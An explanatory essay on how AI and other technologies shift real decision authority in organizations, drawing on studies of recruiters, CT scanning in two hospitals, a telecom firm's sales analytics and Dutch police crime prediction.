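# How AI in Organizational Routines Can Shift Real Decision Authority

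## Formal authority, real authority and the routines of an organization

For most decisions in an organization, a manager, doctor or official holds the recognized right to decide, while other people first collect the facts, discard some options and write a recommendation. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now do part of this preparatory work in hiring, lending, medicine, policing and public administration. The person with the right to decide usually keeps it, but how much of the decision that person still determines depends on details of daily work that contracts and job descriptions seldom record.

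Hiring is an ordinary example. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters about their use of generative AI, which produces text and summaries on request. One senior recruiter had an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps on its own, screen applicants. She said she could "almost blindly" send the 15 percent it approved on to an interview because they had passed the bot. She still felt in control, since she was responsible and the bot would only do what she told it to.

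Being responsible only shows that she signs off on the decision. Instructing the agent does give her a share in making it, because she sets what the agent looks for. But the agent's output determines which applicants meet her instructions, and she says she barely checks it before the interview.

Such gaps bear on a larger worry called gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI seizing power. If the hypothesis is right, much of the loss would happen inside organizations, through convenient changes as modest as this recruiter's that leave everyone's job title the same.

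### Who may decide and who does

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Each of these parties can be a nominal decision-maker, someone with formal authority over a decision, whether or not they determine it.

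Information explains the gap between formal and real authority. In the paper's mathematical model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates them, and each chooses how much effort to spend investigating. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposed, so she has real as well as formal authority. If she learns nothing, she is better off approving his proposal than guessing, because some of the projects would do her serious harm. His favorite is on average worth something to her, since their interests partly overlap. The subordinate then has real authority, because she has no grounds for reversing him even though she could do so at any moment.

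The right to overrule is therefore worth about as much as its holder knows, and whatever keeps a superior from learning moves real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole name several such conditions:

- Overload: a superior with too many activities in her charge has little time for each, and ends up endorsing proposals that she would have turned down had she looked into them.
- Urgency: checking delays the project, so the sooner a project will be obsolete, the more cursory the check. Outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it.
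- Lenient rules: these leave the subordinate more room. A superior's reputation for stepping in only on important matters has a similar effect.
- Several superiors: each may leave the checking to the others, or the subordinate may play them off against one another.

The last condition can also have the opposite effect. Superiors who disagree have more reason to inform themselves, and if each holds a veto, one of them may well use it.

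Even an uninformed superior keeps some leverage. In one variant of the model, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the worst project. This works only if she can verify the evidence, which is hard when the recommendation is only a score.

The gap between formal and real authority can benefit a firm. A subordinate who expects to get his way puts more effort into finding good projects, and Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a well-run firm always operates with some overload. A recruiter with several hundred machine-scored applications is in much the same position as the uninformed superior in their model, but screening software does not search harder when nobody checks it, so the recruiter's loss of control may bring no offsetting benefit.

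The subordinate in the model is also a person with a career and preferences of his own. But several people shape a software recommendation, including the vendor's engineers, the manager who set the cut-off score, and the recruiter who wrote the instructions. When a nominal decision-maker loses real authority, any of them may have gained it. Some of it may rest with no one, where the output follows from patterns in an AI model that nobody chose and nobody can easily inspect. The phrase "the AI decides" does not distinguish between these possibilities, which call for different remedies.

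### The routine as described and as performed

Organizations do most of their regular work through routines, which are repeated patterns of action involving several people, such as hiring, setting prices or handing over patients between shifts. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, describe two aspects of a routine that the organization scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland first distinguished in 2003. The "ostensive" aspect is the general idea people have in mind when they talk about a routine such as "hiring". The "performative" aspect consists of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". A routine needs both, because people could not recognize or repeat the pattern without the general idea, and nothing would happen if nobody acted. Feldman and Pentland took the two terms from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who had used them to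 distinguish power in principle from power in practice.

Feldman and colleagues warn against the persistent habit of mistaking written procedures for the routine itself. A manual may differ from both what people think they do and what they actually do.

A case without any AI shows how authority can shift while the formal description of who decides stays the same. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, followed the housing department of a large state university, which hired about 350 students a year to live and work in its residence halls. At first, applicants applied to each hall separately, and each hall did its own screening, interviewing and choosing. Everyone found this wasteful. A central administrator then designed a common screening process. Applicants attended two class sessions, current staff scored them during group exercises, and only those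 above a certain score went on to the halls for interviews. The building directors, who ran the halls, still interviewed and chose from the applicants who reached them.

The hiring routine kept its named steps of applications, screening, interviews and offers, but the pool of candidates changed. Central screening produced applicants of more uniform quality, which pleased the central administrators, who used them to build a system of trained specialists across all the halls. Many building directors disliked the result because they wanted mixed teams that resembled the residents. Under the old routine, one hall had knowingly hired a young man with a reputation for partying, partly because he would get on with residents whom other staff could not reach. Some real authority over who joined the staff had passed from the directors to administrators in the central office. The directors noticed and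 began to bypass the official process.

A description such as "screen, interview, select" leaves out who wrote the criteria, how many files reached the person selecting, and how long that person had to read them. All of these can change without anyone having to amend the description, so authority can shift without anyone having to approve it. The recruiters' accounts fit this pattern. One director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his team uses Google's Gemini to transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager about a vacancy, sort it into themes and help generate the interview questions and scoring rubrics, after which "we don't have to do too much". He also insisted that his organization does not use AI for any real hiring decisions. He is right in the sense that a person makes the final selection, but the software has helped define what counts as a good answer before the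 interviews begin.

### Between the recommendation and the signature

A handful of terms describe what can happen once a system's recommendation reaches a person, or before it does.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override | A human decision that departs from what the system recommended | A recruiter interviews an applicant whom the software scored low |
| Rubber-stamping | Approving a recommendation without a check that could have changed the outcome | A manager rejects forty low-scored applicants without opening a file |
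| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong | The software reports a missing license; the recruiter sees the license on the résumé and rejects the applicant anyway |
| Agenda control | Power over which options and which evidence reach the person who decides | The software forwards five names out of three hundred, and the manager chooses freely among the five |
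| Deskilling | Loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice | After years of automatic summaries, a recruiter struggles to assess an interview from her own notes |

Rubber-stamping already has legal consequences. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, which require extra safeguards. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the report gives no figure more precise than "many". In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager approves the rejection of every candidate the software marks red. The ICO counts those rejections as automated despite the manager's approval. In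 the same process, a manager may have weighed a successful candidate's score, profile and answers. One manager can therefore hold real authority over some applicants and only formal authority over others in a single hiring round. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), describes the regulator's test as whether a human can exercise real influence before the decision applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

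A superior may leave a recommendation alone because she lacks information, or because she knows the facts and lets a minor matter go. Aghion and Tirole call only the first case rubber-stamping, but the two look identical from outside. This is one reason why the override rate, the share of recommendations that people override, is hard to interpret. An excellent tool would produce a low rate, and so would an inattentive reviewer. Aghion and Tirole saw a related flaw when they suggested counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. A subordinate who knows that his preferred project will fail does not propose it, so the count misses some of the superior's influence.

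A count of overrides misses agenda control, since nobody can override a rejection they never see. Even a manager who carefully studies five shortlisted files exercises no judgment over the other 295 candidates. Evidence can also be filtered out before it reaches the manager. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he passes AI summaries of his interviews to the hiring manager and that people very rarely go back to the full transcripts, although these exist.

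Deskilling happens more slowly, and it erodes the skills that any later check depends on. Surati and colleagues found signs of it mainly among junior recruiters. Some participants described the opposite, such as a recruiter who has AI explain technical job descriptions she would otherwise struggle to follow. Both findings come from what recruiters said about themselves and their colleagues, not from tests of their skills.

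### What long observation can reveal

Much of the evidence on shifts in real authority comes from ethnography, the long observation of people at work, usually combined with interviews and documents. Feldman spent about 1,750 hours over four years in the housing department. She attended meetings, shadowed supervisors and their subordinates, and had lunch with them. In the last year, she also collected 10,000 electronic messages. She set out to learn why routines stay the same, but changed her question when she found that most of them were changing.

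Feldman saw that information had stopped reaching the building directors. An organization chart and a count of interviews would have missed this change, since the directors were still in charge of their halls after the reform and still conducted interviews. Before the specialist system, a director who heard of a suspected case of bulimia in her hall met with her staff to inform them and organized support. Under the new system, a staff member with a similar suspicion went to the hall's specialist in eating disorders, who went to an outside expert. The building director found out at the end of the year, when the resident would not move out. He was still responsible for the hall but no longer had the knowledge he needed to exercise that responsibility, which is how people lose real authority in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

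This level of detail limits how much a researcher can study. Feldman studied one department of one university, mostly from the viewpoint of a single unit, which she says welcomed her. Organizations with something to hide are less likely to welcome an observer. A lone observer also decides what to record and may grow close to the people she observes. Feldman took part in some of the department's work and later wrote a book chapter with one of the central administrators, who were one side of the disagreement over hiring. A study like hers can show that authority moved and how, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

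Interviews let researchers cover more workplaces than observation does for the same effort, but in less detail. Surati and colleagues interviewed recruiters in eight sectors, asking them to reconstruct their most recent hire. They had to message 560 people to find 19 of their 22 participants, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. One recruiter told them that she did not necessarily have to double-check whom her AI filter had removed. Only somebody sitting beside her could have recorded whether she sometimes did and what she found.

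## CT scanners in two hospitals: who ran the scan

Stephen Barley, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this kind of close observation in the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals that were about to start using computed tomography (CT) scanners. These scanners take X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. Barley's dissertation, *The professional, the semi-professional, and the machines* (1984), led to a widely cited 1986 article, *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*. The scanners contained no AI, but Barley recorded over many months who decided how to scan, and he could compare two similar departments that had introduced the same technology.

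According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, Barley began observing months before the scanners arrived, so he knew how people had worked without them. He stayed for nearly nine months after the machines came into use, shadowing doctors and technologists and sorting their exchanges into recurring "scripts", such as a technologist asking what to do next. He also tracked what share of the decisions each group made. In *Images of Imaging*, his article on the fieldwork's methods, he disputes that participant observation and quantitative analysis are at odds.

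Earlier research had attributed changes in organizations to technology, to people or to both, and had found support for each view, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*. Barley sought to explain why the results varied. He suggested that the distribution of expertise between the two occupations might account for much of the difference between the hospitals he studied. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) later turned that suggestion into a mathematical model in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*.

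### Two occupations and one new machine

Radiologists are doctors who read medical images to make diagnoses. Technologists operate the imaging machines and rank below radiologists. With X-rays, the two could work almost without talking. Standard procedures specified which images to produce, such as four in certain positions for an arm. Technologists could follow these procedures with little idea of how to read the images, and radiologists could read the images without being able to make them.

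CT came with few standard procedures. The radiologists also changed their minds about how to scan as they looked at the images, so whoever ran the machine needed some sense of what the images might show. Operating the machine and reading the images had been separate skills in X-ray work, but they overlapped in CT.

The formal ranking did not change. The radiologists kept their authority over diagnosis, and they could also choose who ran the scanner and whether to be in the room. But the new machine left unsettled who would make the operating decisions, meaning the many choices about how to carry out a scan.

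### Suburban: the radiologists leave the room

The hospital Barley called Suburban opened its CT unit with a radiologist and four technologists. The radiologist and two of the technologists were new hires with CT experience, and the other two technologists came from elsewhere in the radiology department. The radiologist said how he wanted a scan done and often explained why. The technologists asked questions ahead of time and justified what they had done, and he then confirmed it. Black and colleagues note that his explanations often grew into long conversations about disease and interpretation, which were unusual in other scanning areas. As the technologists proved competent, he gave them more discretion, and by the end of the third week the group had begun to solve problems jointly.

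On day 21, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. The technologists now knew more about CT images than most of the doctors who outranked them. Openly correcting a radiologist would have been an affront, so when a new one asked an irrelevant question or made a faulty suggestion, the technologists supplied the right information while trying not to appear to teach. Barley called this script "clandestine teaching". In other exchanges, which he called "role reversals", a radiologist asked a technologist whether an image showed disease, and the technologist gave an interpretation. After one such incident, a technologist said nervously, "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job."

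The radiologists were uncomfortable too. They found the computer baffling, worried about making a serious mistake, and began blaming technologists for equipment faults. The technologists concluded that the radiologists knew less than they should. The two groups dealt with the tension by avoiding each other. The technologists made routine decisions on their own, while the radiologists withdrew to their office and saw the scans only after they were complete.

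In the first weeks, the radiologists made most operating decisions. A change in the rota and a series of awkward conversations then shifted real authority over how to scan to the technologists. The radiologists still made the diagnoses, but from images they had done little to shape, which gave the technologists a modest form of agenda control. Embarrassment, like overload and urgency, can keep a superior uninformed. To take back control of the scanner, a radiologist would have had to learn to run it in front of subordinates who already knew how.

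### Urban: permission without knowledge

The other hospital, Urban, started with two radiologists whom Black and colleagues count as experienced. One came from outside with CT experience, and the other was a department member who had kept up with the literature on body scanning. The eight technologists were skilled in X-ray and other imaging, but none had used a body scanner.

Here the radiologists gave orders, usually without explaining them. They often contradicted their earlier orders and took over the controls themselves. The technologists found this arbitrary. They kept asking for directions, partly because they did not know what to do and partly because they thought the radiologists' orders were unpredictable. The radiologists took the constant questions as a sign that the technologists were not trying to learn, and tightened their control.

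Four weeks in, the radiologists tried to break this dependence by staying out of the scanning area, so that the technologists would have to decide for themselves. But the technologists had never been able to see a method in the radiologists' orders, and instead of working by trial and error, they went to the office and interrupted the radiologists. The radiologists grew irritated and answered with derision. At the end of the sixth week, they returned to the scanner and the old pattern resumed.

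Radiologists at both hospitals retreated to their office and left the operating decisions to the technologists, with opposite results. Suburban's technologists took over these decisions because they knew how to make them. Urban's technologists lacked the knowledge that gives a subordinate real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, so the radiologists were making the decisions again almost at once.

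On day 105, Urban moved the four technologists whom the radiologists considered least competent out of the unit. Radiologists new to CT began rotating in, while the experienced ones took up duties elsewhere in radiology. A very similar staffing change had soured relations at Suburban, but at Urban it improved them. The new radiologists readily asked the technologists for technical advice. The technologists gained discretion, but the radiologists stayed in the room, and the two groups ran scans together, each giving and taking direction.

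| Hospital and phase | Start | Radiologists with CT experience | Technologists with CT experience | Who ran the scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suburban 1 | Opening | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | Technologists, with the radiologist present and deciding much |
| Suburban 2 | Day 21 | 1 of 6 | No staffing change | Technologists, with radiologists in their office |
| Urban 1 | Opening | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Radiologists, by command or by hand |
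| Urban 2 | After four weeks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Technologists, who kept asking for directions |
| Urban 3 | End of week six | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Radiologists again |
| Urban 4 | Day 105 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Both together |

In their last phases, both hospitals had a few experienced radiologists, several novices and technologists who knew the machine. Staffing therefore cannot explain why the radiologists left at one hospital and stayed at the other.

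### What the share of decisions shows

Barley's graphs plot the percentage of operating decisions that radiologists made over time. At Suburban, the radiologist made the majority at first, and the technologists made a large share after the staffing change. At Urban, the radiologists made a high percentage for much longer and ran many scans themselves. The technologists there made an appreciable share only after day 105. Barley described Suburban as more "decentralized" and Urban as more "centralized", with Urban's doctors keeping more of their traditional authority throughout the 37 weeks.

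Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, disputes that contrast. He reanalyzed Barley's data with three statistical changes. He applied an arcsine transformation, a common adjustment for percentages, which tend to vary less near 0 and 100 than in the middle. He replaced Barley's straight line with a power curve, which allows change to speed up or slow down. He also used fewer variables to separate the phases. In this analysis, the two departments did not differ in how fast they decentralized or in how many phases they went through. Hunter recommends that researchers state in advance what difference between two organizations would count as a different outcome.

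This weakens any claim that authority moved faster at Suburban, but it does less to weaken the account of how authority moved. The staffing changes happened on known days whatever curve fits the data, and Barley saw the radiologists leave the scanning area at one hospital and stay at the other. The percentage of decisions made by technologists does not reflect that difference. A technologist's decision counts the same whether the radiologist is standing by, ready to speak up if something looks wrong, or is down the corridor. Anyone who wants to know whether a supervisor still holds real authority needs to know which of these situations applies.

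### How doing the task decides who learns it

Black and colleagues wanted to know why the hospitals started on different paths and then kept to them. Their model simulates the two groups over 260 days. Each group has a stock of operating knowledge, the fraction of scanning procedures it can carry out. In the model, people add to this stock by making decisions about scans, and they never forget what they have learned.

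The groups divide the work according to what they know. Technologists carry out every procedure they have mastered, even if the radiologists have mastered it too. Radiologists carry out those that only they know. The procedures that nobody knows yet matter most for the future, because people learn by attempting them, and the model tends to give these to whichever group knows more. If R is the radiologists' operating knowledge divided by the technologists', the radiologists' share of the new procedures is

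R^a / (1 + R^a)

The exponent a expresses how strongly the radiologists favor the more skilled group. Black and colleagues set it at 2, which they call a mild bias toward efficiency. If the radiologists know twice as much as the technologists, R is 2 and the share is 4 / (1 + 4), or 80 percent. With an exponent of 1 it would be 2/3, or about 67 percent, so the bias adds about 13 percentage points.

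The published equation puts the last exponent outside the bracket, as R^a / (1 + R)^a, which is almost certainly a misprint. As printed, it would give radiologists who knew twice as much only 4/9, or 44 percent, of the new procedures, and two equally skilled groups would split them 25 to 75. A larger exponent would also shrink the radiologists' share, but according to the article, values above 1 favor whoever is more skilled.

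Black and colleagues inferred the starting values from Barley's descriptions. They set the radiologists' operating knowledge at 50 percent in both hospitals. The technologists start at 10 percent at Urban and 30 percent at Suburban, where the figure is an average of two experienced and two inexperienced people. The rows below the first two in this table follow from the equations, with the exponent in its corrected place.

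| On the first simulated day | Suburban | Urban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' operating knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| Technologists' operating knowledge | 30% | 10% |
| Knowledge ratio R | 1.67 | 5 |
| Radiologists' share of procedures new to both groups | 74% | 96% |
| Radiologists' share of all operating decisions | 61% | 88% |
| Technologists' share of all operating decisions | 39% | 12% |

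In the model, a group learns at a speed proportional to the gap between the share of decisions it makes and the share of procedures it already knows. At Suburban, the technologists' gap starts at about 9 percentage points (39 minus 30) and the radiologist's at about 11, so the two learn at a similar pace. At Urban, the technologists' gap is under 2 points and the radiologists' is 38, so the radiologists learn more than twenty times as fast. This raises the ratio, which gives them still more of the new procedures. Over the simulated months, Suburban's technologists come to dominate the scanning, while Urban's learn almost nothing. The only difference between the two runs is the 20-point difference in what the technologists knew on the first day.

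Operating knowledge alone does not explain why the radiologists at Suburban withdrew. A radiologist could comfortably let a technologist run the scanner, but trouble began when the technologist could also read the images. Black and colleagues therefore added a stock of diagnostic knowledge for each group to their model. The radiologists' stock has a floor, because medical training carries over to any kind of image, and the technologists' has a ceiling, because experience on the job was unlikely to replace medical school. Both groups gain diagnostic knowledge only from scans with a radiologist present.

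The "threat of role reversal" in this larger model is the fraction of diagnostic knowledge that technologists have and radiologists lack. Even a small threat sharply reduces the time radiologists spend in the scanning room. At Suburban, the first radiologist's explanations had given the technologists a little diagnostic knowledge by day 21. When novice radiologists arrive in the simulation, that knowledge is enough to drive them out of the scanning room, which slows learning for everybody. The radiologists stay ignorant of CT, so the threat persists and continues to keep them away. In a run without the staffing change, the early collaboration continues.

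At Urban, the radiologists' domination had kept the technologists from learning much about operating or diagnosis. By day 105 the technologists still knew too little to embarrass a newcomer, so the new radiologists stayed in the room and both groups learned quickly. Working relations in Urban's last phase were thus good partly because the technologists had had few chances to learn for fifteen weeks, whereas a teacher's generosity had contributed to the trouble at Suburban.

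Black and colleagues also ran the model from other starting points and scored each run by how much useful knowledge the unit had after nine months. The unit reached 99 percent of its potential when both groups began as novices and 96 percent when both began as experts. It reached only 55 percent when expert radiologists were paired with novice technologists. The researchers conclude that the balance of expertise between the groups matters more than the total amount.

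The scoring makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. The score combines only the technologists' knowledge of operating the scanner and the radiologists' knowledge of diagnosis, so a radiologist's skill at running the scanner adds nothing to it. A unit whose radiologists read scans perfectly but whose technologists never got beyond 10 percent would score exactly 55. The score measures how far each occupation has mastered its traditional job, not the quality of the scans or the diagnoses. Barley's data contain nothing on whether the diagnoses were right.

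The model's agreement with events at the two hospitals is also weak evidence for it, because Black and colleagues built the model from Barley's account and adjusted it against the same account. The model shows that their explanation is consistent and that large differences can grow from small ones, but testing the explanation would require data from other hospitals. The model also treats each occupation as a single learner, although the experienced technologists at Suburban may well have taught the other two, and it leaves out courses and conferences where radiologists could have caught up in private.

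### Where the comparison with AI stops

A CT scanner produces images that a person has to interpret, and it makes no recommendations. Radiologists at the two hospitals never had a machine's proposal to approve or override, so the study cannot show how people behave when they do. All the authority that moved passed from some people to others. The scanner changed which knowledge mattered, and the technologists at Suburban happened to have that knowledge.

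The decisions that moved were also limited to how to make a scan, and diagnosis remained the radiologists' job at both hospitals. Role reversals came closer to shifting diagnosis, but the radiologists ended those by leaving. Black and colleagues point out that the radiologists could do this only because they ranked far above the technologists. Radiologists could dominate when they knew more about operating the scanner, but technologists with the same advantage could not, because the radiologists were free to leave with their authority over diagnosis intact. The theory does not cover workplaces where the gap in rank is small or where more than two occupations are involved.

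The feedback between doing a task and learning it should also apply to AI tools, but the knowledge may end up elsewhere. The new radiologists at Suburban failed to acquire a skill that their colleagues had, but they could have asked those colleagues about it. When software takes over part of a task, people on both sides of an occupational boundary may lose practice at the same time, including practice in diagnosis if the software reads the images. Improving the tool may then depend on an outside vendor, and a department that wanted the decision back would have no one in the hospital to learn it from.

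## Sales analytics in a telecom company: how pretending to comply backfired

At Barley's hospitals, the people who knew how to run the scanner could usually expect a say in how to use it. Sales staff at a large telecommunications company lost authority over their work despite still knowing their customers well, because the company came to value a different kind of knowledge. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2020) describes how the sales staff responded when data scientists introduced models to predict what business customers needed. The staff disliked the change but pretended to go along with it. Management concluded that the models were working and adopted them in full, and the sales staff eventually lost their jobs.

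The two-year field study is part of a larger project that lead researcher Stella Pachidi wrote up in her doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (Pachidi, 2016). The thesis covers a clash in the sales department over what counts as knowledge, how staff presented their work in the company's records, and the pretended adoption of analytics. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016), a companion paper on the records, draws on 77 interviews, 85 hours of observation and 66 documents, gathered over 24 months. Feldman did far more observation, so this research relies much more on what people said about their own work. They were fairly frank, and some described entering false figures.

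### Two ways to know a customer

About 100 account managers looked after the company's business customers. Those with large customers had 15 to 20 each and visited them often. Those with small and medium-sized customers worked in pairs, each pair sharing 250 to 300. When a customer showed interest in buying, the account manager registered a "lead", and a product specialist prepared the offer and closed the deal. Yearly bonuses depended on sales targets, and sales managers pressed anyone who fell behind. But the account managers largely decided which customers to call, when, and about what.

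The account managers based these decisions on their personal relationships with customers. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), a summary of the study, they had frequent lunches with their contacts, took them to sporting events and kept track of their family lives. The data scientists worked from large sets of historical data and were unfamiliar with selling. They claimed they could predict what customers would do without knowing them personally. *What Happens When Analytics Lands in the Organization?*, an earlier conference paper on the case by Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, contrasts the analysts' trust in data and algorithms with the account managers' reliance on intuition and rules of thumb.

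Each approach could pick up things the other missed. An account manager might hear over lunch that a customer planned to open a new office, long before any order or invoice reflected it. A model could compare that customer with thousands of others, which nobody could do from memory. The company might have used both, but *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) found that the two groups could not combine their ways of working.

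Pachidi and colleagues explain the conflict with the idea of a "regime of knowing", which determines what is worth knowing, which actions count as ways of finding it out, and who has the authority to decide those matters. In the old regime, an account manager could justify a sales call by saying that he knew the customer. In a regime where only predictions from data count as knowledge, that statement doesn't justify the call, even if it is true. An account manager's objection at the telecom company therefore counted only to the extent that management accepted that he knew the customer.

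### From pretense to full rollout

According to the 2020 article, the account managers claimed to use the models to find sales opportunities while avoiding any real change in how they worked. Pachidi and colleagues call this "symbolic conformity". Scholars had generally seen such pretense as a safety valve that lets people keep working in their own way. Pachidi told Cambridge Judge Business School that people often do this with little thought, playing along with a new system because they have no time to question it or do not want to look like bad colleagues.

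The data scientists concealed how little the account managers used the models and told management that the new approach was a great success. The researchers call this "symbolic advocacy". It depended on the account managers pretending to comply, because open refusal would have been hard to present as success. The pretense also became harder to drop, since an account manager who wanted to warn management that the models had contributed nothing would have had to admit that he had hardly used them. Management heard the data scientists praise the models, and the account managers, who had the most reason to object, did not contradict them.

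Management then introduced the models in full. Predictions replaced personal contact as the department's main source of knowledge about customers, and the account managers became redundant. Pachidi and colleagues warn that management can make such a radical change "without any real evidence" that the new methods work better than the old ones.

### What the records could hide

The account managers were already used to giving management figures that suited them. To forecast revenue, the company's customer database multiplied the estimated value of each possible sale by a percentage based on its status: 20 percent for a suspected opportunity, 40 percent for a lead and 100 percent for a completed sale. A lead worth €1 million therefore added €400,000 to the forecast. It also attracted pressure from managers and attention from colleagues who wanted a share. Some account managers entered €100,000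 instead, which added only €40,000. They raised the figure when the specialists began preparing the offer, and the software kept no record of the change.

Other false entries made the account managers look busier. The company expected them to have a lead for every product range with every customer, and a regular report listed the gaps as "white spots". A fake lead for one euro added 40 cents to the forecast and removed the white spot. One account manager said this got you "off the hook".

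The manager of sales intelligence told the researchers that salespeople and their own managers discussed the real figures among themselves, and put some data in the system so that headquarters would not bother them with questions. This shows that senior managers were used to reading figures that their staff had arranged for them. The account concerns the customer database, not the prediction models, so it does not show how anybody faked the use of a prediction.

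Even an honest count of how often staff used the models would not have shown whether the models helped. Suppose 100 account managers each close ten sales in a quarter, all through personal contacts, and each reports that five of the ten began with a prediction. Management would credit the models with 500 sales, although the company would have made all of them without the models. To find out what the models added, management would have had to check that staff really followed the predictions, then compare sales with and without them.

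By pretending to use the telecom company's models, the account managers prevented a proper test of them, so it is unclear whether the models were any good. Even a proper test might have produced different results for different salespeople. The American Marketing Association's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2024) summarizes research which found that the value of predicting which customers are about to leave depended heavily on the customer's previous revenue and probability of leaving, and on the salesperson's abilities and view of the technology.

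The account managers claimed to follow the models' predictions but sold in their own way, so they were deciding more than they appeared to. The recruiter who forwarded her AI agent's choices almost blindly was the opposite case. An override rate based on the account managers' claims would have been close to zero, which would have made it look as if the models already ran the sales process.

This kind of pretense predates AI and is not confined to one company. According to HRD's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, the Harvard professor Das Narayandas saw salespeople refuse to enter data in the first sales software because they feared exposing how they really won deals. Carrier Management (2017) reported on a separate ethnography of a telecom sales unit, in which researchers warned that pressure for numbers leads staff to produce them unethically. More recently,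 HRZone described online posts in which employees admitted exaggerating their use of AI and inventing time savings to show their bosses, though such posts cannot show how common the practice is.

### Who held the authority

Several decisions were at stake, and different people made them.

| Decision | Before the models | During the pretense | After the full rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which customers to approach, and with what | Account managers | Account managers, who claimed to follow the models | Largely the predictions of models that data scientists had built |
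| What counts as knowing a customer | Account managers, by custom | In dispute | Data scientists, with management's backing |
| Whether to adopt the models and keep the account managers | Senior management | Senior management, relying on what the data scientists told it | Senior management |

Senior management had formal authority over the rollout and the jobs throughout. However, it did not know whether the models worked, so, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, it accepted the proposal of the people who seemed to know. This gave the data scientists much of the real authority over the rollout. They also had a form of agenda control, because they kept the low usage from management.

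The models ended up with the smallest share of decision authority. Their predictions came to determine the selection of sales opportunities, and some of those predictions presumably followed from patterns in the data that nobody had chosen. But people argued for the models, approved them, and decided that the company no longer needed account managers.

Management must have approved the rollout, but only at the end of the process. Until then, the account managers could still choose their customers, but that choice was becoming harder to defend. Each time they claimed to have used a prediction, they weakened any objection they might later raise, and each favorable report from the data scientists weakened it further. Neither the claims nor the reports needed anyone's approval, and the account managers probably saw their claims as a way of keeping control.

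### Whether the jobs would have gone anyway

According to Pachidi and colleagues, the pretense "significantly contributed" to making the models look effective, which led to the full rollout, and the rollout made the account managers redundant. The researchers studied the department as events unfolded, so they have good evidence that the account managers pretended and that the data scientists hid it. It is harder to establish that management acted because of what it was told. Management may have had other reasons to replace the account managers, most obviously cost. A company that pays one person to look after 15 to 20 customers has a financial motive to welcome software that is expected to do part of the job, regardless of reported usage.

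Events at a multinational energy company make this alternative more plausible. Aydin Bergfalk describes them in *Intelligence as Situated, Ethical, and Attentive* (2026), having been one of the consultants who interviewed the company's sales agents about a customer database with AI-generated leads. The agents praised the software but left some visits and failed sales attempts out of it, partly because the entries counted in their performance reviews. Unlike the telecom company's management, the business managers there knew that agents were using the database less than they had hoped. They went ahead with further AI features anyway, and asked the consultants how to get the agents to use the database more. The company also had a long-term plan to move small and medium-sized customers to a self-service platform without sales agents, which threatened the agents' jobs whether or not they used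 the database.

A general decline of personal selling could also explain the telecom case. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Data analytics* (2016), Pachidi said she had observed that analytics tends to prevail over relationship-based selling, which often becomes obsolete. If personal selling is declining in many companies, the pretense at the telecom company explains less of what happened there. Customers do not seem to be driving the decline, at least at the energy company, where most business customers would have paid extra for an agent they knew. But a company may abandon a service its customers like if it expects to save more than it loses.

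The evidence hardest to reconcile with the 2020 account comes from one of its co-authors. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), a study of how the Dutch police put staff between a prediction model and its users, briefly summarizes earlier work on the telecom case. It says that the account managers refused to engage with analytics at all, that their dispute with the data scientists grew into a serious conflict, and that layoffs followed. It does not mention pretending. Both versions could be true if the account managers quarreled with the data scientists while assuring management that they were cooperating, or if some people refused and others pretended. But if open refusal also ended in layoffs, the pretense may have changed little except how easily management reached its decision.

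The fieldwork is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the models worked well in practice and management responded to the results. It cannot show what would have happened if the account managers had been honest, because there was no similar department in which they were. Pachidi and colleagues call the outcome an "empirical surprise", which means they developed their explanation after seeing the outcome. Budgets and staffing plans from before the rollout would be the most useful further evidence. If management had already planned to cut the sales force, the pretense at most made the cuts easier to justify. If management decided on the cuts only after hearing that the models were a success, the account managers probably contributed to their own redundancy.

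## Crime prediction in the Dutch police: the officers who explained the map

A group of office staff in the Dutch police had the job of explaining a crime-prediction model's predictions to the people who sent out patrols. They never found out how the model arrived at a prediction, and they eventually gave managers their own judgments instead. The telecom company's account managers did something similar when they hid from management that they were ignoring a model. The account managers lost their jobs, whereas the police staff gained a place in management meetings.

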